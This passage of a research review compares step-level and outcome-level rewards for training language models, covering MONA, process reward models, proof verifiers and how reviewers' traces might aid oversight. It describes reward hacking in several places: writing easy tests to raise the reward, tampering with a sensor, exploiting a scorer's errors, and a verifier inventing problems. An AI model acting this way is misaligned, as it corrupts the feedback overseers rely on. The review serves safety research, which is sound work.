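Other theoretical work finds larger gaps. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies models that collect their own data by trial and error. It gives an efficient method for learning from outcomes, but also constructs a two-step problem where learning from outcomes takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With a reward for each step, the number of attempts grows only with the square of the number of features. *The Deterministic Horizon*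 (2026) reports that step labels were 6.7 times as sample-efficient as outcome labels for chains of 20 steps.

### Rewarding steps on foresight

Step-by-step feedback doesn't prevent reward hacking if a model can use one step to make later rewards easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this with a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It changes what each step is trained to maximize:

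ordinary reinforcement learning: reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps

MONA: reward for this step + supervisor's approval

The approval is the supervisor's prediction of how useful the step will be, and it must not depend on what happens afterward. The model can still learn to make long-term plans, but only plans whose steps look promising to the supervisor in advance.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which the researchers scored using those tests. The tests earned a reward for being correct, but not for covering the whole problem. Suppose a simple set of tests and a thorough set each earn 1 point, and the code earns 1 point on the simple tests but 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training favors the simple tests, with a total of 2 points to 1.6. MONA gives the model no reason to prefer them, because the reward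 for the code doesn't count toward the choice of tests.

The results matched this reasoning. Ordinary training led to higher measured rewards than MONA, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The setup was artificial because the researchers prompted the model to act as a bad programmer to give training room to improve it.

MONA can't prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. In another experiment, reward hacking came back when the approval depended on actual outcomes. The method would also make it hard to learn something like "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues see MONA as preparation for models whose plans people can't evaluate, and don't recommend training today's systems this way.

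Good approval may also be difficult to get. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used a small grid game in which a program can earn extra points by tampering with a sensor. With perfect approval, the program did the intended task 99.9% of the time and never tampered. With approval from a trained model, the program in the best run also never tampered, but it did the task only 11.9% of the time. The cause was probably too little training, since that run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. A program that rarely finishes the task also provides little evidence about whether the approval is safe.

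### Step supervision in 2026

Researchers still use step labels in 2026, but many no longer come from people. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists human annotation, automated judging and rollouts as common sources. In a rollout, a model finishes the same partial solution many times. If 80% of attempts that start just before a step reach the right answer, and 30% of those that start just after it do, the step scores −0.5. Jia and colleagues prove that scores based on this change in success rate lead to the best policy, while the success rate after the step can be misleading if used alone. Rollouts don't need human labels, but a program must be able to check the final answers.

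Step rewards can still help. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) used them to train data-analysis agents that scored 78.7% on one benchmark and 64.8% on another, better than agents trained only on outcome rewards. The outcome-only model's outputs became less varied, and its reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps.

But *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that step scorers often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. One cause is the training data, in which even a failed solution usually contains many correct steps before its first mistake. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using these scores as the main reward, because a model can learn to exploit a scorer's errors. More generally, optimizing a visible process can make it less informative, as Farquhar and colleagues argue about monitoring systems.

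Some researchers are therefore replacing learned scorers with programs. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a program to check whether each step meets a formal specification, so it needs no step labels. The method works only where someone can write the specification.

Proofs in ordinary language are harder to check this way, and they have no final number to compare with an answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts grade whole proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, then trained a verifier to predict the grade and list any problems. An expert's grade is an outcome label, although the proof being graded is itself reasoning.

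A verifier trained only on grades could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade while listing problems that didn't exist. So experts also graded the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained a second verifier to check them. Adding the second verifier's feedback to training raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed equally accurate. But the second verifier also measured that quality, so part of the gain could come from the first verifier learning to write analyses that the second scores highly.

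In the last two rounds of training, automated labels replaced human ones. The program ran many analyses of each proof and gave it a low grade if enough of them found problems that further checks confirmed. The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university math competition where the top human score was 90. Experts graded its proofs, so people could still check the work of a model that outscored every contestant.

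### When the model knows more than the reviewer

Step labels depend on people understanding the steps. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design, where a developer can reward a layout for using little power without knowing how to design one, but judging each design decision takes an expert. MONA's approval also depends on people understanding the steps. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that experts can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Scalable oversight research tries to widen that area, while MONA tries to keep the model within it.

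A process trace could show how much of the work a reviewer checked before approving it. Reviewers often can't check everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people overseeing an AI grader first tried to grade every test themselves, then decided this was unachievable and proposed checking a subset.

Suppose a model writes a 60-page proof with a 20% chance of containing one serious error, equally likely to be on any page. A reviewer approves the proof. The table shows the probability that the approved proof contains the error.

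| Pages read | Chance of noticing the error if they read that page | Chance of an error after approval |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 80% | 4.8% |
| First 40 | 80% | 10.4% |
| All 60 | 0% | 20% |

The label would be the same in all three cases. A trace would show that the reviewer in the second row stopped at page 40. If the approved proof contains an error, there is a 71% chance it is in the last 20 pages. A second, equally skilled reviewer who read and approved those pages would lower the risk of an error to 4.8%. Without the trace, the second reviewer might read the first 40 pages instead, which would take twice as long and lower the risk only to 8.3%.

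But we can't use the trace to tell the first row from the third. In the third row, the error depends on a fact that the reviewer doesn't know, so reading every page doesn't help. For example, an assumption on page 12 might invalidate a step on page 52, and the reviewer might read both pages without seeing the connection. Their eyes would pass over the crucial lines as they would any others, so nothing in the recording would mark those lines as important.

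Training a model to copy reviewers' attention could make matters worse. If reviewers only glanced at page 52, a model that could already identify what was wrong with the page might learn to ignore that evidence.

Records of doubt seem more promising. Suppose the reviewer returns to page 23 three times before approving the proof. They may suspect a problem that they can't identify, and a more knowledgeable model could examine that page more closely. The model would use the trace to decide what to check, so the reviewer doesn't have to be right. But the page might only contain difficult notation, and the doubt adds little if the model can check every page thoroughly anyway.

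A model can also find possible errors for a person to check. Shao and colleagues found that confirming a reported problem is easier than finding one. Traces might help a model learn to point reviewers to the right evidence, as gaze did for image questions even when it didn't improve accuracy. Reviewers would still have to understand that evidence.

### The missing experiment

One aim of *Confirmation bias* was to find out how the most successful human judges work, so that models could imitate them and give better training feedback. But a search found no experiments that trained models on traces of overseers' work in assisted review, in debate, or in the training of strong models by weaker supervisors.

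The closest study is *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which recorded 36 people's gaze, bodily signals and computer activity as they worked on programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that weren't obvious. Participants were often very confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it. The study is about how people oversee an agent, and it doesn't establish whether a model could learn from the recordings.

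The lack of direct tests is part of a wider gap. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

A direct test could use code or proofs with planted errors, including some that the reviewers don't know enough to catch. Researchers would compare models trained with and without the reviewers' traces, using the usual controls of scrambled traces and extra verdicts bought for the same money. The most important measure would be how many errors each model finds that the reviewers missed, because a model could match the reviewers' verdicts more closely just by learning to miss the same errors.
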